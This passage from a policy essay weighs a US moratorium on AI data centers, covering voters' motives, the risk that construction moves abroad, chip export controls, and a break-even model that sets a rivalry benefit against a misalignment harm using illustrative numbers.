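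### Bills, water and safety

People often want to stop data centers for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Newsweek lists utility costs, damage to land and water, noise, and secret deals with local officials. In a Pew survey that AIAIAI.FYI cites, 54 percent of American adults said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

Safety motivates some of the leaders. Sanders says that technology companies put humanity's future at risk, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners, links concerns about AI safety with concerns about data centers. It cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 79 percent of voters thought safety more important than innovation in AI, while 55 percent of Republicans and 85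 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their own community. The poll shows that many voters hold both views, but not that they oppose data centers because of AI safety.

The difference matters because each motive leads to a different law. A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would require data centers to have their own power source, which could satisfy voters worried about electricity prices while still letting AI companies get all the compute they want. It might even speed up construction where the wait for a grid connection is long. The House passed a weaker bill on costs, and one Senate Democrat blocked it because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Neither side was arguing about how soon dangerous AI would arrive.

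A moratorium that passes because of high utility bills will probably end when somebody solves that problem. A government that wants to slow AI would need to make lifting the moratorium depend on AI safety. The Sanders bill does tie the lifting of its moratorium to national safeguards, though Lacalle objects that Congress could take so long to agree on them that the ban would never end.

### Whether building would move abroad

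A pause in a single state mostly moves construction to another state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how developers already avoid opposition by choosing friendly places, often far from large cities. A national moratorium would make them look abroad. In the financial model, a one-year delay is enough to put the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada ahead of the United States, though the differences in value are small, with the Emirates' advantage only about 3.5 percent.

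Large data centers already exist outside the United States. Two campuses in the Malaysian state of Johor together draw about 895 MW, more than AIAIAI.FYI's figure for Abilene. But no single region could take over the whole American buildout. Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to need more than 100 GW by 2030, and 100 GW used constantly for a year is about 880 terawatt-hours. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023.

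The export ban in the moratorium bill could limit such a move. It could work quite well for chips, since nearly all of the best ones come from American designers, but controlling who rents them would be harder. IFP cites the White House's claim that a Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand.

If construction did move abroad, the effect would depend on whether the main danger is rivalry or misalignment. If it is rivalry, a campus in Canada that serves OpenAI would provide most of the benefit of the same campus in Ohio. If it is misalignment, the move would cancel most of the moratorium's benefit, leaving only the year or two developers would lose finding new sites. American regulators would also find the campus harder to inspect.

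### A break-even calculation

The government doesn't know which danger will turn out to be the main one, but it can work out how sure it would need to be. Let *p* be the chance that the main danger is misalignment, and 1 − *p* the chance that it is rivalry. Let *B* be the benefit of speeding up under rivalry and *C* the harm under misalignment. Speeding up is worth it if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

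(1 − p) × B > p × C

This rearranges to:

p < B ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is 3 and *C* is 6. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (3 + 6), so speeding up is worth it only if the chance that misalignment is the main danger is below one third. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*.

Suppose the government attaches conditions, such as security standards, access for evaluators and a reserved share of compute for safety research. They slow the programme a little, so *B* falls to 2.5, and they prevent most of the harm, so *C* falls to 2. The threshold rises to 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or 56 percent. A government that thinks the two dangers equally likely would accept the programme only with the conditions.

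Each of the earlier estimates changes these numbers in its own way.

| What the assessor learns | Estimate that changes | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting values | | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| half of the capacity would have existed anyway | capacity added | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| compute drives only half of progress | capabilities brought forward | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| rivals copy half of the gain | response of rivals | 1.5 | 6 | 20% |
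| the developer makes up half of the lost safety work | safety time | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| the government attaches conditions | safety time, with a small loss of speed | 2.5 | 2 | 56% |

Halving the added capacity does not change the threshold, because it reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion. The first two estimates determine how much is at stake, and the next two determine which option to choose. If a programme adds no capacity, *B* and *C* are both zero and the safety question does not arise.

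Higher power bills, strained water supplies and public spending enter as a cost, *K*, that people pay whichever danger is real:

p < (B − K) ÷ (B + C)

With *K* at 1, the threshold for the starting values falls from 33 to 22 percent. If half of the capacity would have existed anyway but the programme cost the public just as much, the threshold would fall to 11 percent. Objections about bills can therefore count against a programme by lowering the threshold, without being treated as evidence about AI risk.

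The same method can compare options. If *K* is again left out and doing nothing has a value of 0, speeding up without conditions is worth 3 − 9*p* and speeding up with them is worth 2.5 − 4.5*p*. Speeding up without conditions is better only when *p* is below 11 percent. Rules on how developers use compute would lower *C* in the same way as the conditions, and would cover every site instead of only those with public support.

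Slowing construction gives up a gain of 3 under rivalry and avoids a harm of 6 under misalignment, so it is worth 9*p* − 3. It beats speeding up with conditions when *p* is above 41 percent. If half of the construction moved abroad and served the same developers, a moratorium would avoid only half of the harm. If the United States also lost the full 3 under rivalry, because the compute went to countries it couldn't rely on, slowing would be worth 6*p* − 3 and would beat speeding up with conditions only when *p* was above 52 percent. A government that put *p* at 45 percent would therefore choose a moratorium if it could keep the chips from moving, and a faster buildout with strict conditions if it couldn't.
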